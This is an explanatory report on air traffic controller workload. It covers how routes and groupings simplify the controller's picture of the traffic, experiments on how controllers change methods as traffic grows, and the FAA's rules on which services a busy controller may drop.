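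Across all 21 people, the EEG index rose with traffic, although the difference between 35 and 45 arrivals was not significant. The researchers then divided the group by how much each person's ISA ratings changed with traffic. In the 12 people whose ratings changed more, the index rose from 25 to 35 arrivals and from 35 to 45, but not significantly from 45 to 55. Radüntz and colleagues suggested that the controllers may have changed their strategy at the highest rate to keep the traffic safe.

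The researchers did not test this explanation, but their data on flight paths offer some support for it. They recorded how far the aircraft that might ask for priority flew before landing.

| Arrivals per hour | Median distance, no request | Range across controllers | Median distance, priority request | Range across controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40.4 miles | 5.9 | 39.1 miles | 1.7 |
| 35 | 44.2 miles | 10.2 | 39.6 miles | 7.8 |
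| 45 | 48.3 miles | 7.9 | 39.6 miles | 14.3 |
| 55 | 47.9 miles | 1.9 | 40.2 miles | 17.2 |

With 25 arrivals, the aircraft flew almost as directly without a request as with one. With 35, the distance it flew varied by up to ten miles between controllers. With 55, all 21 controllers sent it a long way round, and the distances varied by less than two miles. This looks very much like the move from individual to standard routes that Sperandio reported, and like the convergence in Coeterier's experiment. The result is ambiguous in the same way, since the controllers may have had few other options, and it concerns only one aircraft per session.

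Runway capacity may also help explain the ceiling. If aircraft land three miles apart at 150 knots, one lands every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour. The researchers called 55 arrivals highly improbable for a single runway. Beyond about 50, the controller has more aircraft to delay but no more landings to space, and delaying aircraft may be easier than spacing them.

In the other nine people, whose ratings changed less, the effect of traffic on the EEG index narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.064). This doesn't show that their workload stayed flat, because even a fairly large effect can miss significance in a group of nine.

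### What a flat reading can mean

If a measure stays level while traffic rises, the controller may have had spare capacity, the controller may have adapted, or the measure may be insensitive. Two measures proved insensitive in the Madrid experiments, where Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues also had the students wear wristbands that recorded heart rate and skin conductance. Neither changed significantly with traffic, even though ratings and mouse clicks rose in the same sessions, showing that demand had increased. The researchers blamed the quality of the sensors and tasks that were too slow and undemanding to cause much stress.

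Insensitivity of the EEG index is a less convincing explanation for the ceiling in the German study. The index rose further when the pilot asked for priority at 55 arrivals an hour, so it had not reached its limit, although the group was too small to test this properly. Spare capacity doesn't fit well either, because the same 12 people had shown rising workload up to 45 arrivals, and at 55 they no longer shortened the priority flight's path by a statistically significant amount. Adaptation is the best explanation of the three, but the change from 45 to 55 arrivals may have been too small to detect in 12 people.

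Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would need to record the working method along with the workload measure, and give the controller a small second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. In some sessions they could also forbid the less demanding method, for example by not letting the controller use a holding stack.

| Explanation of the flat reading | Working method as traffic rises | Second task | Reading when the cheaper method is forbidden |
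|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Same as before | As good as before | Still flat |
| Successful adaptation | Cheaper | As good as before | Rises |
| Insensitive measure | Either | Gets worse | Still flat |

The second task adds some workload and might make a controller switch to the less demanding method early, so the comparison also needs sessions without it. Researchers should also analyze each controller's data separately. If controllers switch methods at different levels of traffic, the group's average workload can rise smoothly even though no individual's does.

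Even this design would not detect a controller who has overlooked part of the traffic. Navia and colleagues planted two conflicts in the busiest scenario. Only 8 of the 24 students resolved the easier one, which involved two aircraft. The other 16 looked at the pair for 16 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for those who succeeded, and gave almost no instructions. In the harder conflict, which involved three aircraft, the students who failed looked at them for 82 seconds, slightly longer than those who succeeded, so they had apparently seen the problem but not worked out what to do.

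A student who missed the easier conflict would have no reason to change methods, feel busy or neglect a second task, and so would look like someone with spare capacity. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what the controller knows about the traffic, for example by pausing the simulation and asking which aircraft are in conflict.

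## How routes and groupings simplify the controller's mental picture

The students who overlooked a conflict in the Madrid experiment had an incomplete picture of the traffic. An experienced controller's picture may also leave out much of the detail, but that is because the airspace makes the detail unnecessary. If every arrival from the north turns at the same point and descends to the same altitude, a controller who sees an aircraft on that route already knows roughly where it will be in five minutes.

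Davison and Hansman (2003), in *Use of Structure as a Basis for Abstraction in Air Traffic*, worked out how much checking a controller would have to do without routes and groupings. Fifteen aircraft, a normal upper limit for a sector, form 105 pairs, and the controller would have to check every pair about every 30 seconds to leave enough time to prevent a collision. That is three or four pairs per second, before talking to any pilots. Davison and Hansman thought it unlikely that controllers work this way.

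In interviews, controllers described relying on the layout of the airspace. Histon (2002), in *The Impact of Structure on Cognitive Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, used such interviews and traffic data to identify three kinds of simplification, based on standard flows, critical points and groupings. Histon and Hansman (2008), in *Mitigating Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, describe these and a fourth, based on responsibility. They call them structure-based abstractions, which are simplified mental pictures of the traffic based on how routes, boundaries and procedures organize it. A good abstraction lets the controller do the task as well as a detailed picture would, with less effort.

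### Standard flows and critical points

A standard flow is a stream of aircraft that take the same path through a sector. Most flows follow published routes, but some come from local habit. The controller learns what aircraft in each flow normally do, including where they turn and which clearances they need. For example, Histon and Hansman found that controllers in one sector near Boston told 83 percent of the aircraft leaving it for Boston approach control to cross a point called BRONC at 11,000 feet.

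With a standard flow, the controller no longer has to project each aircraft's path separately. A controller in Cleveland said that "standard routings makes projection infinitely easier". Standard routes also make projection more accurate, because many routes bend, and a controller who extends an aircraft's present heading in a straight line will miss the turn. Aircraft have lost separation when a turn in the flight plan surprised the controller.

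Flows also make it easier to notice an aircraft that misses a turn, because it stands out from the others, and they let the controller reuse solutions that have worked before. Staff at the Cleveland center knew never to turn Boston traffic by more than 20 degrees, since a sharper turn would send it toward other aircraft. The controller can then give more attention to the few aircraft that are not in any flow.

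Critical points are places where controllers expect trouble, usually because flows cross or merge there. Suppose two flows merge and all the aircraft fly at 300 knots, or five miles a minute. If an aircraft from one flow will reach the merge point at 10:04 and an aircraft from the other at 10:05, they will be five miles apart, which is the minimum separation. If the controller delays the second aircraft by a minute, the gap doubles, and the controller then mainly has to check that both aircraft keep to their times.

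When two aircraft are heading for the same merge point, the controller can compare their arrival times instead of having to imagine how they will move relative to each other across the whole sector. For 12 aircraft, that means estimating 12 arrival times and checking the 11 gaps between successive arrivals.

Controllers also use critical points to decide where to look. In one sector at Boston Center, flights to Newark made a right turn near the sector boundary. A late turn could take an aircraft into the neighboring sector's airspace, so controllers watched that spot closely. A sector usually has few such places. Histon and Hansman counted an average of two crossing or merge points per sector across Washington Center's 46 sectors.

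Concentrating traffic in this way can create conflicts. *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016) models a planned European system in which aircraft no longer follow a fixed grid of navigation points. The simulated controller had fewer conflicts and took fewer actions, but the conflicts were spread over a much larger area. Whether a human controller would find this easier depends on how much of the work is resolving conflicts rather than finding them.

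### Groupings and responsibility

In a grouping abstraction, the controller treats several aircraft as one object or assumes they behave alike. If five arrivals are heading toward a thunderstorm, the controller can choose which side they will pass and give each the same turn, replacing five plans with one. Controllers also group level flights by altitude, like the French controllers who sorted their flight strips by flight level.

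Controllers can also group aircraft that are not near each other. A controller may assume that all regional jets climb slowly at high altitude, instead of recalling how fast each model climbs. This assumption is less exact, but it is good enough if the controller leaves some room for error.

Responsibility abstractions let controllers leave out work that belongs to someone else. The simplest example is a sector boundary, since the controller next door separates the aircraft on the other side. Controllers still watch some traffic beyond the boundary because it may affect their own. They can also hand some of the work inside their sector to pilots. If a pilot can see another aircraft and agrees to stay clear of it, the controller no longer has to track the distance between the two. But the controller doesn't know exactly how the pilot will maneuver, so it is harder to predict where that aircraft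 will be relative to other traffic.

*Impact of Operating Context on the Use of Structure in Air Traffic* (Davison, Histon and colleagues, 2007) found that controllers used flows, groupings and critical points in approach, en route and oceanic control, although the details differed. These habits therefore extend beyond a few busy sectors near Boston. In *Air Traffic Control Operating Modes and the Management of Complexity* (Büsing and Hansman, 2005), controllers in Reykjavik, who handle oceanic traffic, also estimated that they could manage significantly more aircraft when the traffic was more structured, though these limits were not measured.

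### How many comparisons the shortcuts save

In general, *N* aircraft form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 aircraft make 66.

Now suppose that the 12 aircraft fly in three flows of four. Each flow has three gaps between neighbors, so there are nine gaps to check. If the flows stay apart, the controller can compare them as wholes, pair by pair, which adds three comparisons for a total of 12.

A controller needs to check only neighboring aircraft in a flow, because the first can't meet the third before one of them meets the second. If the controller keeps each aircraft clear of the one ahead, all the aircraft in the flow stay separated.

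If the flows cross, the controller has to compare individual aircraft as well as whole flows. If each pair of flows crosses at one point, the controller has to put the eight aircraft that will pass each crossing in order of arrival and check the seven gaps between them. The three crossings require 21 checks, and the nine gaps within the flows bring the total to 30.

Groups at different altitudes save less than flows, because the controller still has to compare all the pairs within each group. If *N* aircraft form *m* equal groups, each group has

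½ × (*N*/*m*) × (*N*/*m* − 1)

pairs. With 12 aircraft in two groups, that is 15 pairs per group. Histon and Hansman describe splitting the traffic in two as a reduction of more than 75 percent, but that compares one group with the whole. The controller has to check both groups, so the total falls from 66 to 30, or by 55 percent.

| Arrangement | Comparisons with 12 aircraft | Comparisons with 24 aircraft |
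|---|---|---|
| No structure | 66 | 276 |
| Two groups at different altitudes | 30 | 132 |
| Three flows that cross at three points | 30 | 66 |
| Three flows that stay apart | 12 | 24 |

Doubling the traffic more than quadruples the comparisons, whether the aircraft are in two fixed groups or have no structure, so flows save the most work when traffic is heavy. Histon and Hansman caution that the number of pairs illustrates how difficult the traffic is but doesn't define it. Dividing the traffic also adds work, because the controller has to keep track of the groups. With 12 groups of one aircraft each, the controller would have nothing to compare within the groups but would again be following 12 separate objects.

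These shortcuts are safe only if aircraft stay on their routes and at their altitudes. Aircraft in the same flow also need similar speeds, or the controller has to check the gaps often. If an aircraft ten miles behind another flies 60 knots faster, it gains a mile every minute and reaches the five-mile minimum in five minutes. The controller can treat flows as separate only if something keeps them apart, such as different altitudes or a procedure that keeps arrivals and departures on different paths. An aircraft climbing through several altitudes belongs to no group, so the controller has to check it against the traffic at each level it passes.

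One exception can undo much of the reduction in checks. If one of the 12 aircraft leaves its flow, the controller has to compare it with each of the other 11. The remaining flows still need eight checks between neighbors and three between flows, so the total rises from 12 to 22. If a second aircraft leaves its flow, the total rises to 31. Similarly, Histon and Hansman report, based on what one controller told them, that adding an aircraft with unfamiliar conflict points makes the work harder and that adding more than one "compounds the problem".

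### Routes, speeds and altitudes at Boston approach control

Davison and Hansman looked for signs of these abstractions at the facility that handles approaches to Boston. They observed its final approach sector 15 times in August 2002 and interviewed controllers. They also analyzed two days of radar tracks and 13 hours of spoken instructions from eight controller shifts.

The facility's written procedures recommend arrival routes but do not require controllers to use them. Radar tracks showed that most aircraft followed the recommended routes anyway. One controller explained that taking an aircraft off them had a "snowball effect", because the new path would break another restriction and the controller would have to coordinate with colleagues.

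The controllers also standardized altitudes and speeds themselves. They assigned altitudes almost entirely in whole thousands of feet. The most common speed instruction was 170 knots, and three controllers separately confirmed that they had a default speed, which depended on the runways in use. If all the aircraft fly at the same speed, they advance by the same distance each time the radar display updates, so a change in spacing is easy to see. Controllers used other speeds to close a gap in the line of arrivals or to open one for an aircraft from another flow.

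Where two streams of jets merged, controllers kept one at about 9,500 feet and brought the other down to about 5,500. This kept the aircraft safely apart while the controller arranged them in a single line. An aircraft's first instruction in the final approach sector was usually a change of altitude.

This is good evidence that controllers use routes and standard values, partly by choice, but much weaker evidence that they do so to save mental effort, because these practices have other benefits. Whole-thousand altitudes suit the 1,000-foot separation minimum, and a uniform speed helps controllers use the runway's full capacity. Davison and Hansman also did not compare how controllers worked in busy and quiet periods, so their study is not evidence that standardization increases with traffic.

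One observation suggests that controllers departed from the usual route when doing so did not complicate the overall traffic pattern. Jets arriving over BRONC sometimes passed the airport on the opposite side from the recommended one, but only when there was little traffic from another entry point, SCUPP. Even then, controllers kept the number of merging flows in the final approach sector at two.

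### Finding conflicts at a point, along a line or across an area

Davison and Hansman called for experiments to test whether structure improves controllers' projections. Histon and Hansman later ran one with 12 graduate students from MIT's aeronautics department. The students watched simulated traffic, and their only task was to spot aircraft that would come within five miles of each other.

Each student saw three layouts. In all of them, aircraft crossed a square sector from left to right or from bottom to top, at the same altitude and at constant speeds.

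- In the point layout, both sets of aircraft flew in single file, so conflicts could occur only where the two lines crossed.
- In the line layout, only one set flew in single file, and conflicts could occur anywhere along its path.
- In the area layout, both sets were spread out, and conflicts could occur over a large part of the screen.

Histon and Hansman made the layouts as similar as possible in other ways. Each had 52 aircraft and six conflicts, with 6 to 12 aircraft on the screen at a time. Aircraft that were not in conflict always passed at least 15 miles apart, and the students knew this, so they didn't have to judge borderline cases. Different students saw the layouts in different orders. When a student pressed the space bar, the simulation froze until they had selected the two aircraft they thought would conflict.

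The students spotted conflicts earliest in the point layout and latest in the area layout, and the differences between all three layouts were statistically significant. They also missed more conflicts and raised more false alarms in the area layout than in the point layout. About 90 percent called the area layout the hardest, and nobody called it the easiest. Half complained that it had too many aircraft, although every layout had the same number.

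That complaint fits the idea that people see a line of aircraft as one object, as do some remarks the students made while watching, such as "the gap is too big", which treats two aircraft and the space between them as a unit. Others named individual aircraft and compared them pair by pair. But some students often forgot to think aloud, so Histon and Hansman could not test whether those who talked about flows did better than those who talked about pairs.

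The experiment shows that concentrating conflicts in one place makes them easier to find. It is less clear whether this simplified the students' mental picture of the traffic as a whole, because in the point layout a student could do well just by staring at the middle of the screen. Histon, Hansman and colleagues (2002), in *Structural considerations and cognitive complexity in air traffic control*, acknowledge that researchers can only infer the complexity of a mental picture, as with workload.

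The simulation also ran at 50 times normal speed, so an aircraft took about 45 seconds to cross 200 miles. Controllers normally have minutes to compare pairs of aircraft, and the advantage of the point layout might be smaller at normal speed. The students gave no instructions to aircraft, so the experiment covers finding conflicts but not controlling traffic.

### Four operating modes

Standard routes save controllers effort but often make flights longer. Histon and Hansman therefore proposed that controllers have distinct operating modes, each a set of methods suited to a range of traffic load.

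In **opportunity mode**, the controller considers each aircraft individually and looks for ways to improve its path, such as a direct route to the far side of the sector. The controller compares aircraft pair by pair, which is manageable because there are few pairs.

In **route structure mode**, most aircraft stay on the standard routes. The controller relies on the flows to keep them in order and concentrates on the aircraft that fly elsewhere.

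**Congestion mode** begins when the routes fill up and aircraft within a flow get too close to each other. The controller then has to take some of them off the route to fly a longer path or hold.

**System shock** is a response to a sudden event that makes the routes unusable, such as a thunderstorm or a neighboring sector that stops accepting handoffs. The controller has to compare aircraft pair by pair again, but with far more aircraft than in opportunity mode. In the earlier example, the number of comparisons would rise from 12 to 66, and the controller may lose the picture.

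Histon and Hansman think that controllers change modes as traffic nears the most complexity they can tolerate, a limit that differs between people and probably depends on fatigue. If a controller could keep up with 20 comparisons, for example, seven aircraft would be too many to check pair by pair, because they make 21 pairs. On a single route, where only neighbors need checking, the same controller could handle 21 aircraft.

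The change from opportunity mode to route structure mode resembles the move from direct to standard routing that Sperandio found. The change to congestion mode does not make the work easier, because the controller again has to plan individual paths for aircraft that no longer fit on the route. The methods therefore do not take less effort with each change, and the biggest reduction comes from the first.

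### Excess distance at different levels of traffic

The idea of the modes came partly from traffic data. In *Estimating the En Route Efficiency Benefits Pool*, Howell, Bennett and Bonn (2003) measured how much farther aircraft flew through American en route centers than they had to. For each flight, they compared the distance flown between entering and leaving a center with the great circle distance between those two points, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. They expressed traffic as a percentage of each center's maximum so that they could combine data from different centers.

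The average excess distance per flight rose steadily until traffic reached about 30 percent of the maximum, stayed nearly flat between 30 and 70 percent, and then rose slightly. Histon and Hansman interpret this to mean that controllers give fewer shortcuts as traffic builds up, until most aircraft are on the standard routes. More traffic then makes little difference to the average, because each new flight takes the same routes. Above 70 percent, some aircraft have to fly even farther because the routes are full.

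Conflicts between aircraft seem to account for only a small part of the extra distance. *Free Flight En Route Metrics* (Bennett, 2004) reports a calculation for one sample day with 0.47 potential conflicts per flight. Keeping aircraft five miles apart would add 1.4 miles per conflict, and keeping them ten miles apart would add 3.6. Avoiding conflicts therefore explained only about 6 to 16 percent of the excess distance. The rest could have other causes, including the layout of the routes.

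However, the data are not direct evidence that controllers changed their methods. Traffic is lightest at night, when the mix of flights is different and military airspace is probably more often open to airliners, so shorter paths may be available whatever method the controller uses. A center also contains many sectors, so when it is at half its maximum traffic, some may be crowded and others nearly empty, and the average combines them all.

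According to Bennett, Oakland Center had more traffic than Albuquerque Center and a higher proportion of arrivals and departures, so each center needed its own baseline. The 30 and 70 percent marks describe a national average and are not thresholds at which a particular controller changes methods.

### A merging task with 84 aircraft

Büsing and Hansman wanted to see whether one person working one sector would show the same pattern. Their participants were ten MIT students and four air traffic control trainees near the end of their training. Two streams of aircraft entered on the left of the screen, merged, and exited on the right. All the aircraft were at the same altitude, and participants could change only the aircraft's headings and speeds.

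The participants had three objectives, in this order of priority:

1. Keep all aircraft at least five miles apart.
2. Make aircraft leave the sector ten miles apart and at 300 knots.
3. Give shortcuts when possible.

Each participant handled 84 aircraft in one session, and the aircraft entered at a varying rate. The simulation ran at ten times normal speed. If a participant had done nothing, about 38 percent of the aircraft would have been in conflict at the merge point.

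Histon and Hansman analyzed the results for up to 15 aircraft at a time, the range that all participants experienced. With few aircraft, most flights got a shortcut. At about six aircraft, flights that stayed on the route began to outnumber those that got a shortcut. Between 8 and 15 aircraft, about 60 percent stayed on the route and no more than 15 percent got a shortcut. Above ten aircraft, more than a third flew farther than the route required.

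The participants' instructions also changed as traffic increased. In light traffic, most heading instructions sent an aircraft directly to a point farther along its route, as a shortcut. With more than ten aircraft, over three-quarters of heading instructions sent the aircraft off its route, and speed instructions became less common. Büsing and Hansman found that participants gave about one heading instruction per aircraft in light traffic, fewer with six to nine aircraft, and almost two with eleven. They suggested that one instruction took the aircraft off its route and the other brought it back.

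Performance on the objectives worsened in a definite order, starting with the ten-mile spacing, which a quarter of the aircraft violated once nine were on the screen. In Büsing and Hansman's earlier analysis, which assigned aircraft to traffic levels differently and counted only gaps that were too small, violations rose from 10 to 40 percent between seven and nine aircraft. Performance on the exit speed worsened next, at between 9 and 11 aircraft depending on the analysis. Losses of separation increased sharply above ten aircraft, and above 14, an average of at least one pair was too close together at any moment.

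| Aircraft on the screen | Main change |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Aircraft on the route outnumber those with shortcuts |
| 7 to 9 | Ten-mile spacing fails much more often |
| 9 to 11 | Exit speed fails much more often |
| Above 10 | Most heading instructions lead off the route, and losses of separation increase sharply |
| Above 14 | At least one pair too close together on average |

### Were the participants shedding tasks or running out of room?

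Histon and Hansman describe the order in which performance failed as progressive task shedding, which means dropping or postponing less important tasks to get the most important ones done. But their route had room for only about nine aircraft at the required ten-mile spacing, so with more than nine, participants could keep that spacing only by taking some aircraft off the route. The failures that began at seven aircraft may have been partly a choice, but above nine the task itself had become much harder.

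The same limit affects the evidence for congestion mode. An aircraft at 300 knots flies ten miles in two minutes, which was 12 seconds in the simulation. If aircraft entered more often than every 12 seconds for long, participants had to delay some of them, most obviously by sending them on a longer path. This would produce more off-route headings and longer distances even if the participants had not changed how they thought about the traffic.

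The losses of separation probably happened because the participants couldn't keep up. Lack of room doesn't explain them, since the route could hold 17 aircraft at the five-mile minimum but losses rose sharply above ten. Separation was also the first priority, so the participants are unlikely to have dropped it deliberately. The speed of the simulation made falling behind more likely, since a participant had six seconds to notice and act when two aircraft were one minute from losing separation.

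The fall in shortcuts is the best evidence that the participants changed their method to save effort, because it happened at about six aircraft, when the route still had room. If nine properly spaced aircraft fill the route, six use about two-thirds of the places at the exit. Shortcuts were harder to fit in than with two or three aircraft, because a flight that arrives early may spoil the spacing, but many should still have been possible.

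It is less certain what kind of effort the participants were saving. The total number of instructions per minute stopped rising at about the same traffic level, and Histon and Hansman note that the mouse-driven interface limited how fast people could enter them. The participants may have stopped giving shortcuts because they had no time to click, rather than because they could no longer follow the aircraft individually. Either would be self-regulation, but only difficulty following individual aircraft would support the theory that routes simplify the mental picture.

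There is also some doubt about how distinct the modes are. Büsing and Hansman first looked at the average distance flown and did not find the clear plateau they expected, partly because a few aircraft flew more than 100 extra miles and distorted the average. They then grouped the flights by whether they were shorter than, equal to or longer than the standard route, which showed the change much more clearly. Grouping is a sensible way to deal with extreme values, but they chose it after seeing the data. Participants also moved to the standard route at different points, anywhere from three to seven aircraft, though nobody was still in opportunity mode above seven.

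The published averages combine the students' and trainees' results. The students were useful because they had no training in switching methods and would have to discover for themselves that the route made the job easier. But an experiment with ten students and four trainees, working at ten times normal speed without radio or altitude changes, can't show at what traffic level a professional would switch. Histon and Hansman say the thresholds apply only to the conditions of their experiment.

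When participants handled more than about 15 aircraft, Büsing and Hansman saw an unpredicted pattern that they called a "giving up" mode. Participants got slightly better at meeting the exit speed even though separation had broken down. They had begun to do the easiest tasks instead of the most important ones. Setting the speed takes one instruction per aircraft, while keeping aircraft apart means considering several at once.

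## Which services controllers may drop, and which they may not

Büsing and Hansman gave the participants in their merging task a ranked list of objectives. The FAA also sets priorities for American controllers in Order JO 7110.65, its manual of air traffic control procedures. Some of what looks like a controller's own way of coping with heavy traffic is therefore official policy.

The edition in force is 7110.65BB, whose third set of changes took effect on July 9, 2026. The list of replaced pages in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) does not include the page on duty priority. The wording may differ in the next edition, 7110.65CC, which the FAA's *Chapter 1. General* schedules for December 24, 2026.

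### The order of duties

The main rules are in the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*. Under paragraph 2-1-1, the primary purpose of the system is to prevent collisions. Controllers must also provide "additional services", such as telling a pilot about birds near the airport, "to the extent permitted". The FAA calls these services "not optional", but it accepts that several things can rule them out:

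- the volume of traffic
- a crowded radio frequency
- poor radar coverage or quality
- the controller's workload
- duties with a higher priority
- the physical impossibility of scanning for and detecting every such situation

Traffic volume and workload are different, so a controller with only five aircraft may have good reason to withhold an additional service if one of them has an engine on fire.

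Paragraph 2-1-2 lists the duties in this order:

1. Separate aircraft and issue safety alerts.
2. Support national security, for instance by reporting suspicious aircraft.
3. Give pilots weather information and ask them for it.
4. Provide additional services.

Controllers must give first priority to separation and safety alerts, and additional services have to wait for more important duties. For everything else, the FAA asks controllers to use good judgment. An earlier edition of the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) explains in a note that so many things vary that a standard list of priorities for every situation is virtually impossible. When several actions are necessary, the controller should start with the one most critical for safety.

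Weather information became a separate item on the list only in 2017. According to the FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2017), the agency listed the relaying of weather information among its five most serious hazards in 2015, and a committee then proposed making it a separate duty. So the order of duties is partly based on evidence about which omissions are dangerous.

Under paragraph 2-1-4, controllers normally serve aircraft in the order they arrive, but an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others, and air ambulances get priority handling. The FAA recognizes that heavy traffic may limit what a controller can do for priority flights other than those in distress. It asks controllers to give diverted flights priority only "if able".

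The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, similarly defines air traffic control as a service for preventing collisions and keeping traffic moving in an orderly way. The FAA reprints this definition in its glossary. ICAO treats much weather and traffic information as a separate flight information service. Under its Annex 11, control takes precedence over flight information whenever control requires it. The principle is the same as the FAA's, but ICAO's rule depends on what the control service needs, not on the controller's workload.

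### Where each service belongs

The FAA's wording supports dividing services into three classes, although these are not formal categories. Controllers must provide some services regardless of workload, others unless something more urgent intervenes, and the rest only when they have time.

| Duty or service | When a busy controller may leave it out |
|---|---|
| Separation | Never |
| Safety alert | Never, once the controller is aware of the danger |
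| Traffic advisory to an aircraft on the frequency | When something more urgent prevents it |
| Information on weather that may affect a flight | When something more urgent prevents it |
| Flight following for a new visual flight | When workload is too high |
| Shortcut | When workload is too high |
| Help in avoiding bad weather | When workload is too high |

A safety alert warns a pilot who is dangerously close to the ground, an obstacle or another aircraft. Paragraph 2-1-6 has no exception for workload, but it applies only if the controller is aware of the danger. The 2014 note lists workload among the factors that determine whether a controller can reasonably be expected to notice the danger. A busy controller therefore must not skip an alert for a known danger, but might not notice the danger at all. Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, a guide to the FAA's manual for pilots, accordingly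 says that pilots can expect safety alerts only intermittently.

Traffic advisories are harder to classify as optional or required. They tell a pilot where another aircraft is, which way it is going and, if known, its type and altitude. The FAA's glossary lists them as an additional service, and additional services depend on workload. But paragraph 2-1-21 directs controllers to issue them to every aircraft on the frequency that may come too close to another, except in high-altitude Class A airspace or if the pilot declines them. The paragraph itself sets no workload condition. *Duty Priority, Safety Alerts, and Traffic Advisories* (2010), an FAA bulletin to its facilities, explains that the advisories are usually "not discretionary" and that controllers must issue them when higher priorities do not prevent it.

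The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* has a more specific rule for aircraft whose radar symbols look likely to merge. Controllers must tell the pilots about each other if the aircraft are jets or are at 10,000 feet or above, unless they are separated by more than the vertical minimum. The rule does not apply to aircraft in a holding pattern. If a pilot asks for a heading to avoid the other aircraft and the controller can't provide one, the controller must say so.

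Airliners normally fly under instrument flight rules, and controllers separate them from one another. Pilots of small aircraft often fly under visual flight rules (VFR), which means they stay clear of clouds and look out for other traffic themselves. In much of the airspace they don't have to talk to a controller, but they can ask for radar service, which pilots call flight following. A controller then watches them on radar and warns them about traffic.

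According to the FAA's glossary, en route centers "may" help visual flights when equipment and workload permit. Near airports, under the FAA's *Section 6. Basic Radar Service to VFR Aircraft*, controllers should provide basic radar service "to the extent possible, workload permitting". The same section lists what the service must include, such as safety alerts and traffic advisories. A controller can therefore decline a visual flight because of workload. Once the pilot is on the frequency, the stricter rule on traffic advisories applies, so each flight the controller accepts adds duties that are hard to drop later.

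Which services controllers may drop also depends on the airspace. The FAA's *Chapter 7. Visual* requires controllers to separate participating visual flights from instrument flights and from one another in terminal radar service areas, which surround certain airports. A pilot who asks for radar service there receives separation, which has first priority, but may get only advisories outside these areas.

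Whether controllers give shortcuts depends on their workload. FAA computers automatically apply standard departure and arrival routes to many flight plans, and controllers may give a shorter path "when the workload or traffic situation permits", according to the glossary. The default therefore takes the controller less work than a shortcut. A controller who is too busy to think about shortcuts leaves flights on the standard route, as happened in Sperandio's approach sector with eight aircraft.

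Under the FAA's *Section 6. Weather Information*, controllers "must issue" pertinent information about observed weather to aircraft it may affect. The glossary lists weather information as an additional service, but the direct instruction and its separate place in the order of duties are better guides to its rank. Weather assistance, however, such as suggesting a way around a storm, is an additional service. Air ambulances are an exception because the rules on priority flights direct controllers to help them avoid significant weather.

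Workload can also affect how a controller does a required task. Under paragraph 2-1-3, controllers are to prefer automated procedures to manual ones, and radar separation to other kinds, only when workload and equipment permit. For flights on a timed sequence, they are also to prefer instructions that include the point where the aircraft will rejoin its route. These take more thought than a heading alone, and a busy controller may give the simpler instruction.

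### Six demands in five minutes

Suppose that an approach controller has a dozen aircraft on the frequency. Routine calls and checks will take 200 of the next 300 seconds, which leaves 100 for anything else. Six demands then arrive almost together, with these invented times:

- A departing jet asks for a direct route, which requires a telephone call to the next sector (40 seconds).
- The pilot of a small plane calls for the first time and asks for flight following. The controller would have to identify the plane on radar and enter its details (45 seconds).
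- Heavy rain lies 20 miles ahead of an arriving turboprop (15 seconds).
- A second small plane, already receiving flight following, will pass close to a propeller-driven cargo plane in about two minutes (20 seconds).
- Two airliners at the same altitude will be less than three miles apart in 90 seconds unless one of them turns (25 seconds).
- A third small plane on the frequency is descending toward a ridge (10 seconds).

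Together they need 155 seconds. The rules lead to a different order from that of the calls. A controller who took them in call order would spend 85 seconds on the shortcut and the new visual flight, and the third small plane might hit the ridge during that time.

| Order | Action | Running total | What the pilots hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn the plane near the ridge | 10 s | An alert to check altitude immediately |
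| 2 | Turn one airliner and check that it turns | 35 s | A new heading; the other crew may hear nothing |
| 3 | Call the traffic to the small plane and the cargo plane | 55 s | Where the other aircraft is and which way it is going |
| 4 | Describe the rain to the turboprop | 70 s | Where the rain is and how wide |
| 5 | Refuse the shortcut | 75 s | "Unable", perhaps without a reason |
| 6 | Put off the new visual flight | 80 s | "Stand by" |

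Separation and safety alerts share first priority, so the controller has to judge which is more urgent. The plane near the ridge may have only seconds left. The controller also has to use judgment about the rain, because weather information ranks above additional services. But the turboprop, at 200 knots, is six minutes from the rain, while the small plane and the cargo plane will meet in two minutes.

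Suppose an airliner reports engine trouble and needs 40 seconds of the controller's time. The total rises to 120 seconds, but the controller has only 100. Leaving out the traffic advisory saves the other 20. The controller would be following the rules, but neither pilot would know that another aircraft was about to pass close by.

### What pilots learn when a service stops

As the engine-trouble example shows, the rules cover refused requests and ended services much better than skipped services. Under paragraph 2-1-18, a controller who turns down a request has to answer "unable" and give a reason if time permits. Under the FAA's glossary, pilots may not question why a controller has declined or ended an additional service, and the controller need not tell them.

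A controller who ends radar service altogether must usually tell the pilot. The exceptions are mostly flights where the change is obvious, such as one that has landed. The announcement takes a few seconds of radio time, but it lets the pilot start looking out more carefully, and the controller no longer has to give that flight advisories.

Controllers must also tell pilots of visual flights on first contact if a radar failure makes basic radar service unavailable. The section on that service contains no such requirement for when a controller is too busy. Pilots can find out before takeoff where to expect some services. For example, the FAA (2025) has facilities publish a Letter to Airmen, a notice for local pilots, that lists where an additional service for practice instrument approaches is available.

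No similar rule requires a controller to announce a skipped advisory. Such a rule would hardly work, because a controller with time to make the announcement could give the advisory instead. The pilot hears nothing, so they can't tell a skipped advisory from an absence of nearby traffic. The problem is similar but milder with shortcuts, since a pilot who doesn't ask for one never learns that a less busy controller would have offered it.

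### What controllers drop in practice

The rules show which services controllers may leave out, but there is little evidence of which ones they actually leave out. According to the FAA bulletin, an audit by the agency's own safety oversight service found that controllers had not always issued safety alerts and traffic advisories when the situation called for them. The bulletin gave no counts, so it does not show how common the omissions were or whether they rose with traffic.

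It did describe three near-collisions. In one, a controller had told a pilot about converging traffic ten miles away, then turned from the radar display to answer colleagues' questions. When the controller looked back, the aircraft were passing each other, 100 feet apart vertically by one pilot's estimate. The controller learned how close they had come only when that pilot called to report it.

In another case, a military V-22 was flying at 12,000 feet toward a plane that was climbing to drop parachutists. The controller warned the parachute plane when the V-22 was two miles away. At a closing speed of 300 knots, that would leave 24 seconds before the two met. At the time, one controller was handing the position over to another, and on-the-job training was in progress. The pilots estimated that the aircraft missed each other by 150 feet or less.

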